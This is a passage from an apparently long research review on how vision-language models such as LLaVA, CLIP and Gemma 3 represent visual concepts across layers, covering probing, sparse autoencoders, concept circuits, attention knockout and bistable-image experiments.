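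At layer 18, Lim and colleagues also found what looks like an association that affects a VLM's answer. They asked LLaVA-NeXT-8B whether an elderly person in a photograph was sitting or standing. The person was standing with a walker, but the model answered "sitting", and features for wheelchairs and for sitting were active in the encoder. When the researchers set those features to zero, the answer changed to "standing". The features clearly affected the answer, but it's less clear what activated them, since some of the same people use walkers and wheelchairs, but a walker is also a metal frame that looks rather like a wheelchair. The result also comes from a single photograph.

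### The colour of a grey banana

Colour allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can remove it from a photograph without removing the object. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether an encoder's hidden states for a grey banana still contain information about yellow.

The researchers collected 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical ("canonical") colours and up to five photographs. Some of the colour labels came from an earlier dataset and the rest from Wikidata. Many of the Wikidata candidates were Pokémon characters, so the researchers capped those at 50. White was the most frequent colour, so a probe that always guessed white would be right 13.98 per cent of the time.

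To make the grey versions, they kept only each pixel's brightness and then equalised the histogram, which spreads out the brightness values so that pale objects no longer produce paler images. They averaged the patch vectors at each layer of five encoders and trained linear probes on the averages.

The colour probe was tested only on kinds of object that were missing from its training set. A probe tested on bananas may have trained on lemons and daffodils, but never on a banana, so it cannot have memorised that bananas are yellow. Something in the encoder's vector for a grey banana must therefore resemble its vectors for other yellow things.

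| Encoder | Captions in training | Accuracy on grey images, best layer | Loss compared with colour images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | Yes | 41.5% | 34.9 points |
| SigLIP | Yes | 42.4% | 39.5 points |
| DINOv2 | No | 43.8% | 32.8 points |
| ViT-MAE | No | 40.3% | 35.3 points |
| Swin-V2 | No | 40.2% | 37.1 points |

All five encoders reached about three times the baseline, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty (the 95 per cent interval for DINOv2 runs from 37.0 to 50.7). So training on captions does not seem necessary to reach this accuracy. Size helps a little, as accuracy on grey images rose from 41.8 to 48.0 per cent across four versions of DINOv2 ranging from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

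The grey image contains no yellow, so any information about yellow must come from what the encoder or the probe learned earlier. If it comes from the encoder, then shape and texture are increasing the evidence for yellow even though the colour is absent, which means the encoder associates them with yellow.

The brightness left in the grey images could also explain this result. To check, Chen and colleagues paired each photograph with a version showing the object in a false colour, then turned both grey. A probe could not recover the false colour much better than its baseline, while the canonical colour could still be decoded from both versions. Brightness is therefore unlikely to be the explanation.

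I find a different explanation harder to dismiss, so to speak, on the experiment's own terms: objects that look alike often share a colour.

A probe could learn from the colour labels that leafy things tend to be green, then apply that rule to a leafy plant absent from its training data, even if the encoder contained nothing about green. The link between leaves and green would then be in the probe's weights. Testing lookalikes with different colours, such as lemons and limes, would help show whether the link is in the probe or the encoder. So would training a probe on colour photographs and testing it on grey ones, which would show whether a grey banana activates the same direction as visible yellow. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of input, so their results leave this open.

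They expect the colour information to depend on object identity, so they do not treat identity as a confound. They trained a second probe to name the object in the grey image, then checked whether the colour probe's answer matched the canonical colour of the object the second probe predicted. If the object probe labelled a lime as a lemon, "yellow" counted as correct. In the later layers of every encoder except ViT-MAE, which scored lower, the colours matched in about 55 to 65 per cent of cases. This is higher than the colour probe's accuracy on the true labels, which suggests that its mistakes tend to follow mistakes about the object.

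Object recognition generally kept improving with depth, but colour accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers and then, in several encoders, fell somewhat near the final layers.

Training an encoder as part of a VLM can change these results considerably, though LLaVA's original recipe froze the encoder. Chen and colleagues compared three encoders with their versions in finished VLMs. The table gives the best accuracy on grey images, including at the language model's image positions.

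| Encoder and VLM | Probe | Original encoder | Encoder in the VLM | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, Molmo | Colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| | Object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, mPLUG-Owl | Colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| | Object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| SigLIP, PaliGemma | Colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| | Object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

In mPLUG-Owl, the object probe almost stopped working on the encoder, but most of its accuracy returned later, mainly in the component that connects the encoder to the language model. The encoder had evidently kept the object information in a form that could not be decoded with a linear probe. Probing only the encoder would have led to the wrong conclusion that training had erased this information.

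The models' answers were a poor guide to what they encoded internally. When asked for the typical real-world colour of the object in a grey image, Molmo was right 44.5 per cent of the time and PaliGemma only 4.1 per cent, although colour was equally decodable inside both models.

### Concepts evoked by noise

An encoder's learned structure might also show up when the image is pure noise. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32 1.3 million images of random noise and trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's hidden states from these images alone. They then searched 50,000 real photographs for the ones that most activated each autoencoder feature.

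At layer 3, the features responded to positions in the frame, repetitive textures and birds against water. By layer 6 there were features for furry dogs and for cheeseburgers, and by layer 12 for elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns. The researchers called a feature interpretable if the labels of its top 16 photographs had an average cosine similarity above 0.75, and many features met this threshold. Some also passed a causal test, in which adding the feature's direction to the hidden states of 32 unrelated photographs made CLIP give all 32 the feature's label.

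So the encoder's responses to noise vary along some of the same directions that it uses for dogs and elephants. This does not establish that CLIP detects elephants in noise, because the feature names come from real photographs, which may activate the features far more strongly than noise does, and because the researchers searched for a steering strength that worked.

Suresh and colleagues also report a pattern across layers that resembles the hypothesis of shared activity followed by dominance. They trained the autoencoders twice from different random starting points and compared the concepts found. The overlap was 35 per cent in the first three layers, 14 per cent at layers 5 and 6, and 25 per cent in the deeper layers. They interpret this as a middle phase of wide exploration, after which the model settles on fewer concepts. But overlap between two autoencoders is weak evidence of how many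 concepts are active on any one image. It could be low at layers 5 and 6 simply because autoencoders are less reproducible there.

A second experiment does count active features per image. It used autoencoders trained on ordinary photographs. Cutting images into 28-pixel squares and shuffling the squares raised the average number of active features at layer 6 by 4 per cent, from 966 to 1,004. The increase at layer 7 was close to zero. The hidden state has only 768 numbers, so an autoencoder with 966 active features is hardly sparse, and the 38 extra features are doubtful evidence of 38 extra concepts.

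The paper's main evidence on hallucination involves no images. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT, a text-only model, summarise 1,006 articles. Features active while it read an article predicted part of the variation in how unfaithful the summary was (R² = 0.27 at layer 11). Suppressing ten of these features lowered the average hallucination score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. For images, they tested only whether the number of active features at layer 6 could predict when CLIP would mislabel a photograph, and it did slightly better than chance (AUC of 64.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50). Neither experiment tests whether concepts evoked in an encoder make a VLM report objects that are absent.

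### Concept circuits

Two concepts may be active together without the model using one as evidence for the other. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, offer a way to tell the difference, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state, whereas the transcoder imitates the feed-forward networks that update it. From the input *x* at each layer it computes sparse features *z*, and the features from that layer and all earlier ones together predict the network's output *f*:

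$$z^{l} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{f}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

Each feature therefore has a vector that it writes into later layers and a vector that determines what activates it. The connection from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is the dot product of what *s* writes, summed over the layers in between, with what *t* responds to:

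$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{\,t} \Big\rangle \qquad\qquad \hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s \to t}$$

The raw weight *w* is the same for every image. It can be large by accident for features that are almost never active together, so the researchers multiply it by the rate of co-activation. They call the resulting graph of concepts a global concept circuit.

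To check this, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the activations of the ten concepts most strongly connected to each class with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent. It fell only to 48 per cent when they chose the ten concepts by raw weight alone, and to 50 per cent when they chose them by co-activation alone. Removing random concepts did not reduce accuracy. Co-activation alone is evidently a poor guide to which concepts the model relies on.

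They then compared connection strength with co-activation on photographs of a given class, in a transformer trained on ImageNet. Some concepts were often active with the class but only weakly connected to it, probably because other classes share them. Others were strongly connected to the class but seldom active with it, such as graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. The researchers call these spurious correlations, and earlier work had identified the same two examples. A surfboard feature strongly connected to "beach" but rarely active on beach photographs would be another. However, accidental connections can also have strong weights between features that are seldom active together, and only an intervention can distinguish them from spurious correlations.

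Chen, Li and Peng did intervene in a related case, the Waterbirds dataset, where the background usually matches the bird. A classifier trained on CLIP's last layer recognised only 48 per cent of waterbirds photographed on land. Removing the features that appeared in the circuit for one background but not the other raised this to 71 per cent and lowered accuracy on landbirds by 3 points. However, the classifier had learned the link between water and waterbirds from biased training photographs. CLIP supplied the background features, but the experiment doesn't establish that CLIP itself connects them to the birds.

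The method is also limited for studying scenes, because transcoders imitate the feed-forward networks and capture attention only indirectly. Attention is how an image patch showing sand receives information about the sea.

### Written words and the things they name

Even without a language model, a vision encoder can process language when an image contains writing. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested when an encoder connects the written word "horse" with a photograph of a horse. They made images of the names of 143 kinds of object, in various fonts and sizes. They then trained a classifier on the encoder's hidden states for photographs and tested it on those for the written words, and also did the reverse. The classifier can succeed only if the written words and the photographs of the objects they name have similar hidden states.

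In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, recognition of objects in photographs rose steeply from about 40 per cent of the way through the layers, and recognition of written words from about 60 per cent. Transfer between photographs and words began to rise noticeably only after 90 per cent. DINO and MAE encoders of the same size learned to recognise both, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer.

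To test whether spelling explains some of CLIP's success, Karki and colleagues compared each photograph with the correct word and with an unrelated word one letter away, such as "house" for a horse. In the early and middle layers, the two words were about equally similar to the photograph. In the deepest layers, the correct word was more similar, which spelling alone cannot explain.

Transfer may not require captions, although they are the obvious explanation for the difference between CLIP and the other two. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images without captions, showed some transfer in its deep layers. A 2-billion-parameter version trained on 2 billion images showed little, so the improvement could come from the larger model, the additional images or both.

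The link between a word and its object thus forms much later than the link between an object and its colour, which can already be decoded from the middle layers and from encoders trained without captions. LLaVA-NeXT-8B takes its visual tokens from the second-to-last of CLIP's 24 layers. If that smaller CLIP follows the same pattern across its layers, the language model receives visual tokens from just after the point where written words and pictured objects begin to share a representation.

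## When does an image take on word meaning in the language model?

The language model in a VLM learned most of what it encodes from text. For example, it may link beaches with surfboards because sentences often mention them together. A visual token for a patch of sand can trigger that link only once its hidden state resembles the states that words about beaches produce. Several studies find that this resemblance appears in the middle or late layers, while others find it at the input.

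### Evidence that images and text meet late

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model converts every kind of input into one shared space in its intermediate layers and converts the result back near the output. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from the senses. Much of their evidence concerns text. For example, when Llama 3 processes Chinese, the logit lens ranks the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to 31.

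For images, they compared the hidden states of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs with those of their captions, in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. A cosine similarity is hard to interpret by itself, so at each layer they subtracted the average for mismatched pairs:

$$\text{match}^{l} = \cos\big(h^{l}_{\text{image}},\, h^{l}_{\text{caption}}\big) - \text{mean}\,\cos\big(h^{l}_{\text{image}},\, h^{l}_{\text{other caption}}\big)$$

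Photographs were closer to their own captions than to those of other photographs, although neither model's training explicitly rewards this. Wu and colleagues also gave LLaVA images of a single colour (red, green, blue or black). In the best intermediate layers, the logit lens ranked the right colour word first for just over 20 per cent of the patches, even though these images are about as easy as an image can be.

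Researchers tested whether the shared space affects Chameleon's answers. They gave the model an image showing two colours and, from a chosen layer onward, replaced the hidden states for one colour with a vector for a third, taken from the output matrix. With the best choice of layer, the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases. A word vector can therefore stand in for image patches. The experiment is less informative about timing because the replacement continued through all the later layers.

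Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, looked more directly for the layer where image and text representations meet. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen text model, Gemma-2-2b-it, by training only a linear projector between them. Because the language model never changed, they could reuse sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on its text states. At each layer they measured the autoencoder's average squared reconstruction error on the visual tokens. A low error means a combination of text features can describe those tokens. They also measured what share of the features was active, and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three strongest features matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that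 the encoder's output fits the early layers poorly.

Networks trained separately show a related pattern. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) fitted linear maps between the layers of the image-only encoder DINOv2 and those of text-only models such as BLOOM. On 1,000 MSCOCO images, the maps predicted poorly between early layers and better between middle and later ones. Early language layers could predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made little difference. Removing the background weakened the match, and keeping only the background weakened it further, so the match depends more on what the image shows than on its appearance.

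However, a VLM takes its visual tokens from near the end of the vision encoder, where the match with text is already good. The results from separate networks therefore give no reason to expect a long delay inside the language model.

### Evidence of meaning at the input

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, turned the usual procedure around and made images from words. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the hidden state at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels over 600 steps so that its hidden states pointed the same way:

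$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\; \cos\Big(h^{l}(I) - b^{l}_{\text{grey}},\;\; h^{l}(\text{"Jupiter"}) - b^{l}_{\text{words}}\Big)$$

Here *h(I)* is a weighted average over the image patches, *b*<sub>grey</sub> is the average state for the grey image, and *b*<sub>words</sub> is the average for the 100 words. This optimisation can easily produce meaningless patterns that exploit the quirks of one model, so the final test checked whether a different model, GPT-5, could recognise Jupiter in the result.

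The researchers tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70 per cent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 per cent of the celebrations. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities at any layer.

Naming the category in the question to GPT-5 raised these rates. Without that hint, only the animals were reliably recognisable. With four seasons to choose from, guessing alone would score about 25 per cent. Some images contained writing that described the concept, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. The rates could also be too low, because a failure may only mean that the optimisation went wrong.

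Recognition then collapsed at layers 15 and 20, which doesn't fit the expectation that image and text representations converge in the middle layers. In a simpler test on the same model, from roughly layer 15 to layer 22, the text vectors for "apple" and "orange" were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. InternVL 3 8B had no such collapse, so the cause may be specific to Gemma 3 or to how the method works with it.

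Krojer and colleagues, whose LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in captions, also found that many visual tokens already have word meaning when they enter the language model. They trained projectors for nine combinations of frozen encoders and frozen language models. In almost all of them, between 60 and 85 per cent of the visual tokens were interpretable at every layer. This included combinations with DINOv2, so a projector can make an encoder's output interpretable even if the encoder was trained without captions.

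LatentLens can match a visual token at one layer with text representations from another. Surprisingly, visual tokens at the input were closest to text representations from the middle of the language model, usually layer 8 or 16. In OLMo-7B with a SigLIP encoder, most of their nearest neighbours came from layer 8. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 whichever layer the visual tokens were taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in six off-the-shelf VLMs.

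The layer numbers are approximate, because the researchers stored text states from only eight layers. The Qwen2 result is also worth rechecking, because a few of the hub neighbours discovered later might produce the same pattern if they came from layer 16.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) likewise describe visual tokens as rich in meaning at layer 0, but their evidence is more limited. In PaliGemma-3B, they picked a patch by hand, such as a blueberry in a bowl of fruit, and found that its five nearest neighbours were visually related patches both before and after the projector. The projector evidently preserves some of the encoder's organisation, but a blueberry patch that resembles other patches may still have no connection to the word "blueberry".

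### Different comparisons, different layers

Comparing visual tokens with the language model's input word vectors is a much stricter test. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked, mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whether the name of a labelled object was among the five words nearest to each visual token inside the object's box. At the input, this was true of about 2 per cent of the tokens. The share rose to about 10 per cent after layer 7 and then stayed level.

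Much of the disagreement about timing comes from what each group compared the visual tokens with:

| Study | Visual tokens compared with | Where they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fan and colleagues | Input word vectors | 2% at the input, about 10% after layer 7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Captions at the same layer, output word vectors | Intermediate layers |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features at the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
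| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context, from any stored layer | All layers, including the input |
| Wybitul and colleagues | A concept's text vector at the same layer, with averages removed | Layer 1, for some concepts |

The autoencoder results are fairly consistent with the Mid-Layer Leap. If a visual token at the input resembles text from layer 8 or 16, an autoencoder trained on text from layer 1 will reconstruct it poorly, even though the token already has a meaning. The error will fall at the depth where the text states have become similar to the visual token.

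The size of the vectors could add to the error in early layers. Fan and colleagues found that visual tokens have much larger norms than word tokens, and squared error grows with the size of the vector. If the projector that Venhoff and colleagues trained also produces visual tokens with much larger norms, some of the early error they measured reflects size rather than meaning. GPT-4o's judgements of the feature descriptions should depend less on size, but those judgements also covered only features from the same layer.

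Subtracting averages could explain why images and text match at layer 1 of Gemma 3. If all image states lie far from all word states, but the step from orange to apple points in the same direction in both groups, a direct comparison would find no match. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted each group's average first, so only the direction of the difference counted. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model. Running all five comparisons on one model would be the obvious way to check, but none of the research teams did this.

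Averages over all visual tokens also include many tokens that carry little information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 40 per cent of the tokens hardly changed between images, and Fan and colleagues removed them without lowering benchmark scores. A few tokens can therefore carry a clear signal even when the percentage of readable tokens is low.

They also ran a causal test of whether visual tokens need the early layers, training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which these tokens entered the language model at a later layer. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. A model can evidently do without processing the image in its early layers. But they trained each version separately, so the scores do not measure how much an ordinary LLaVA relies on those layers.

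Visual tokens pass through the early layers almost unchanged, possibly because their norms are large and a given update changes a long vector proportionally less. When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual tokens' norms to a hundredth of their original size, the early layers altered them about as much as they alter text tokens, and the model's visual understanding got worse.

On balance, the evidence suggests that visual tokens already carry word meaning when they enter the language model, in a form closer to its mid-layer text representations than to its vocabulary embeddings. A surfboard signal found in the middle layers for the beach photograph may therefore have arrived with the visual tokens and become readable only later.

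### Depth by type of concept

Different kinds of concept, such as "surfboard", "cartoon", "happiness" and "danger", may become available at different depths. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this by steering six models, including Gemma 3 4B and 27B. For each concept, they computed a difference-of-means vector at the last token from 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and added the vector at one layer at a time. They counted the steering as successful if the model then mentioned the concept.

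The score for how widely the effect was spread across layers is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is near 0 when the effect comes from very few layers and 1 when every layer has the same effect.

| Type of concept | Success at the best layer, average of six models | Spread across layers | Best depth in Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity (cat, apple) | 58.7% | 0.071 | Two peaks, middle and final layers |
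| Visual style (cartoon) | 25.7% | 0.338 | No clear peak |
| Emotion (happiness) | 75.4% | 0.341 | Middle layers |
| Abstract concept (justice) | 25.3% | 0.429 | Late layers |

Unlike the other columns, the last one records the layer at which steering brought each answer closest in meaning to the concept, even if the answer never mentioned it. The two peaks for entities therefore do not mean that steering worked well at both depths. In Gemma 3 4B, the successes with entities came from very few layers (a spread of 0.012).

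Deng and colleagues attribute the middle peak to recognition of the object and the late peak to gradual refinement of the concept. A simpler explanation for the late peak is that the last token's hidden state near the output largely determines the next word, so adding a vector for "cat" there may just make the word "cat" more likely. The depth assigned to abstract concepts is also uncertain, since steering towards them failed about three times in four even at the best layer. The image pairs came from different sources for each type (edited photographs for entities, stock photographs for abstract concepts), so some of the differences in depth may come from the images.

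The two sizes of Gemma 3 had similar depth profiles, but other model families had different ones, so the layer range found for "emotion" in Gemma does not reliably predict the range in Qwen or LLaVA. All the vectors came from the last token, so the experiment measures when a concept can influence the answer, which may be well after the visual tokens first encode it.

### From the image to the answer

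For LLaVA to answer a question about the beach, information has to move from the image positions to the last position in the sequence, and only attention can move it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced its route by cutting attention between chosen sets of positions at chosen layers. This technique, attention knockout, sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that nothing passes along those connections. The researchers then measured the change in the probability of the original answer:

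$$\text{change} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%$$

If blocking the question's attention to the image at certain layers lowers the probability of "wood" from 0.8 to 0.2, a change of −75 per cent, those layers must normally carry important information from the image to the question.

They applied this to four LLaVA models and six types of question, such as whether a door is wood or metal, with about 920 image–question pairs per type. In the lower layers, general information from the whole image moved to the question's word tokens. In the middle layers, information about the objects in the question moved to the same tokens. In the higher layers, the combined information moved from the question to the last position. Neo and colleagues' ablations in LLaVA-1.5 are compatible with this route.

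The answer appeared first in lower case, then with a capital letter in later layers. With a lens that tracks single vocabulary entries, this change from "up" to "Up" could be mistaken for one concept overtaking another.

Zhang and colleagues blocked a window of neighbouring layers at a time, so the boundaries between stages are approximate. They also used only questions that the models answered correctly, and many of these named the relevant objects. The route may differ for an open request such as "Describe this picture", which doesn't name an object for the model to attend to.

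Activation patching provides another check. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, Shanbhag and colleagues saved hidden states from layers 2 to 4 and inserted them at layers 15 to 17 of the same run. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities for the next word stay the same. Replacing the late text states with early ones changed the output greatly (an average of 34.23), while doing the same with the image states barely changed it (0.20). Inserting early image states in the middle layers had a somewhat larger effect (0.89).

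Shanbhag and colleagues take the small effect as proof that visual tokens hardly change between early and late layers. The information flow that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA suggests another explanation. If the information has already moved to the text positions by layer 15, the model may use the image positions little after that, and replacing their contents would make little difference even if the visual tokens had changed. Attention to the image peaked at layer 16, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Inserting late image states from a different photograph would help settle the question. If the answer still barely changed, the late layers would not be using the image positions much.

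### Recognising something too late

A model that is shown a photograph of the Sydney Opera House and asked "Who designed this building?" has to get from the picture to the building's name, and from the name to Jørn Utzon. Researchers call these two-hop questions. Models may fail at them even when they can name the building from the photograph and can name the architect when the question mentions the building.

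A likely explanation comes from text-only models. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model must work out "France" before it can retrieve "Paris". *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that models such as Llama 3 8B resolve the intermediate answer in their lower layers and use it in their upper layers. A hidden state passes through each layer only once, so if the intermediate answer appears too late, the fact the model needs may be available only in earlier layers.

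The researchers tested this with back-patching, which means copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This often corrected answers the model had got wrong. In those cases the fact must already have been in the model's weights, but the intermediate answer had appeared in too late a layer for the model to retrieve it.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) applies this kind of explanation to VLMs. The early layers can start adding facts to the hidden states of the words "Sydney Opera House" when a question contains them. But if the building appears only in a photograph, the model may not identify it until the middle layers, after the layers that would have supplied the architect's name.

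Visual tokens could have meaning at the input, as the evidence suggests, and still not benefit from the early layers that recall facts. A token can encode "large white building by the water" without identifying the building. Even a token that did identify it would resemble text representations from layer 8 or 16, whereas the early layers learned to add facts to names in the form that names have at the input. Visual tokens with large norms would also change little in response to whatever those layers added.

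The same limit might apply to some associations. The model must recognise Bondi Beach before it can link the image to Sydney, but it could link any beach to surfboards as soon as the visual tokens arrive, because that link requires only a rough idea of the scene.

Recent models still have trouble with such questions. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks:

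| Test | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the thing in the photograph | 35% | 47% |
| Answers the question from the photograph | 6% | 11% |
| Answers when the question names the thing | 8% | 14% |
| Answers when given facts about the thing identified from the photograph | 15% | 22% |

Naming the pictured subject in the question improved results by only 2 or 3 percentage points, so most failures have little to do with the photographs. In those cases, the model either lacked the facts or gave an answer that the benchmark did not accept. Late recognition might explain the small gap, but so might a complete failure to recognise the subject, which happened in more than half of the cases.

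A cleaner test would include only things the model can name from a photograph and facts about them that it can recall from text. It could then compare the model's direct answers with those it gives after writing the name first. The written name re-enters the model at the first layer as ordinary word tokens, so recall can begin as usual. If late recognition is the problem, writing the name first should recover many of the missing answers.

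## Are related concepts active together before one dominates?

Visual tokens probably carry word meaning when they enter the language model, so this meaning need not first form in the middle layers. The hypothesis is only that several related concepts are active together in those layers and that one dominates later. The closest tests use pairs such as duck and rabbit, male and female, or black and red, rather than beach and surfboard.

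### What the hypothesis predicts

Let $s_A^l(x)$ and $s_B^l(x)$ be the signal strengths of two related concepts, A and B, after layer $l$ on image $x$. Each is measured against an unrelated concept, such as "trombone", so a score of zero means the concept is no more active than the unrelated one. If related concepts are active together before one dominates, both scores should be near zero in the first layers and positive in the middle layers. In the late layers, the gap between them should widen and keep the same sign until the output.

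The two concepts have to be active on the same image, which averages cannot show. A better measure takes the weaker of the two signals on each image and then averages:

$$J^l = \text{mean}_x \, \min\big(s_A^l(x),\; s_B^l(x)\big)$$

If one image scores 1 for duck and 0 for rabbit, and another scores 0 for duck and 1 for rabbit, each animal averages 0.5 but *J* is 0. If both images score 0.5 for both animals, each animal still averages 0.5 but *J* is 0.5.

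The hypothesis fails if *J* stays near zero at every layer. It also fails if the leading concept changes just before the output, because the hypothesis predicts that the dominant concept stays ahead. A widening gap between A and B does not by itself show that B is suppressed, since A may rise while B stays constant.

Badly chosen or overlapping concept vectors can make *J* positive when only one concept is active. If the "duck" and "rabbit" vectors both pointed partly towards "animal", a hidden state that encoded only "animal" would raise both scores, so a third animal would be a better baseline than a trombone.

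### Duck or rabbit

Some drawings can be read in two incompatible ways. The best known is the duck-rabbit, in which the duck's beak can also be the rabbit's ears. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed it to five LLaVA models. Models may have memorised such a famous drawing, so they also generated 50 new ones that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit after a quarter turn. For each new drawing, they made one control with a duck and a rabbit side by side and two that each showed only one of the animals.

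The researchers asked for a list of every animal in the image, started the answer with "I see a", and examined the most probable continuations. At the angles where LLaVA-1.5-7B was undecided, continuations naming more than one animal had 12 per cent of the probability, compared with 98 per cent for the side-by-side controls. The model can therefore list two animals, but it usually reports only one when the drawing is ambiguous.

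To find out what happened to the other reading, Takatsuki and colleagues used direct logit attribution. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the final score for a word is a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step:

$$s(w) = u_w \cdot h^{0} + \sum_l \big(u_w \cdot a^l + u_w \cdot f^l\big)$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores for "bird" and "rabb" (the first piece of "rabbit") both rose steeply from about layer 20 of 32 and competed until the output. Between layers 20 and 26, most of attention's contribution came from the image positions. The model therefore represents both readings even when it outputs only one. But the shared activity starts later than the hypothesis suggests and doesn't end before the answer.

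The researchers used the logit lens to locate the two readings in the image. On the original duck-rabbit, some patches decoded as a bird and others as a rabbit. When the researchers set the hidden states of one animal's patches to zero, the model's probability of reporting that animal fell nearly to zero.

Averaging cannot explain the patches, because they come from a single drawing. A shared "animal" direction is also unlikely to explain them, since it would tend to make the same patches decode as both animals. The rising word scores are weaker evidence because the question was about animals, so the score for "horse" might have risen too. The curves cover only "bird" and "rabb".

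Adding a hint such as "It starts with 'r'" gave the hinted animal 23 to 43 per cent of the probability on ambiguous drawings, but only 3 to 5 per cent on control drawings of the other animal alone. This is some evidence that "rabbit" is not an available answer for just any drawing of an animal.

Rotating the drawing changed how many patches decoded as each animal, and the final scores broadly followed that balance. Hints worked differently because they cannot alter the visual tokens in LLaVA. Information from a hint moved to the last position mainly between layers 15 and 20, and changes in the text positions' attention queries to the image explained only about 3 per cent of the hint's effect.

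If the losing animal stays active, something else must stop the model from adding "and a rabbit". Takatsuki and colleagues suspected that it was the number of objects. When they asked how many objects were in the image, all five models answered "1" for the ambiguous drawings and "2" for the side-by-side controls, with probabilities of at least 0.87. They then copied single visual tokens from a control into the run on the matching ambiguous drawing. A few of these tokens made "2" more likely relative to "1" and "and" more likely relative to a full stop. Most of these few tokens did not decode as a bird or a rabbit.

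A drawing that can be seen as a raven or a bear, depending on which part is the background, gave a similar result. Three of the models gave a lower probability to it showing one object, and 43 to 51 per cent of their probability went to continuations naming both animals. The two models that gave one object a fairly high probability named only one animal. But the count doesn't fully explain the result, because in Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B some visual tokens affected "and" without affecting the count.

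This mechanism applies to rival identities for one object, so it would not stop a model from mentioning both a beach and a surfboard.

### Gender in ambiguous pictures

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, report that an association peaks in the middle layers and then weakens, which is closer to the hypothesis. They used pictures of workers whose gender is not visible, such as a firefighter in full gear. An image generator made the pictures, usually 60 for each of 15 occupations, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender.

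Their measure, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), builds on LatentLens. At a given layer, it compares a visual token with stored vectors for female words ("mother", "her") and male words ("father", "his") and finds the *k* nearest, usually 20:

$$\text{LALS}(t, l) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i \qquad g_i = +1 \text{ (female word)}, \; -1 \text{ (male word)}$$

If 14 of the 20 nearest words are female, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. A picture's score is the average score of the 5 per cent of its tokens that lean furthest in either direction.

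Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked the score on scenes that were identical except for the people in them. An empty kitchen scored close to zero, and adding a man or a woman moved the score in the right direction where the person stood. Randomly reassigning the words' gender labels removed 98 per cent of the signal.

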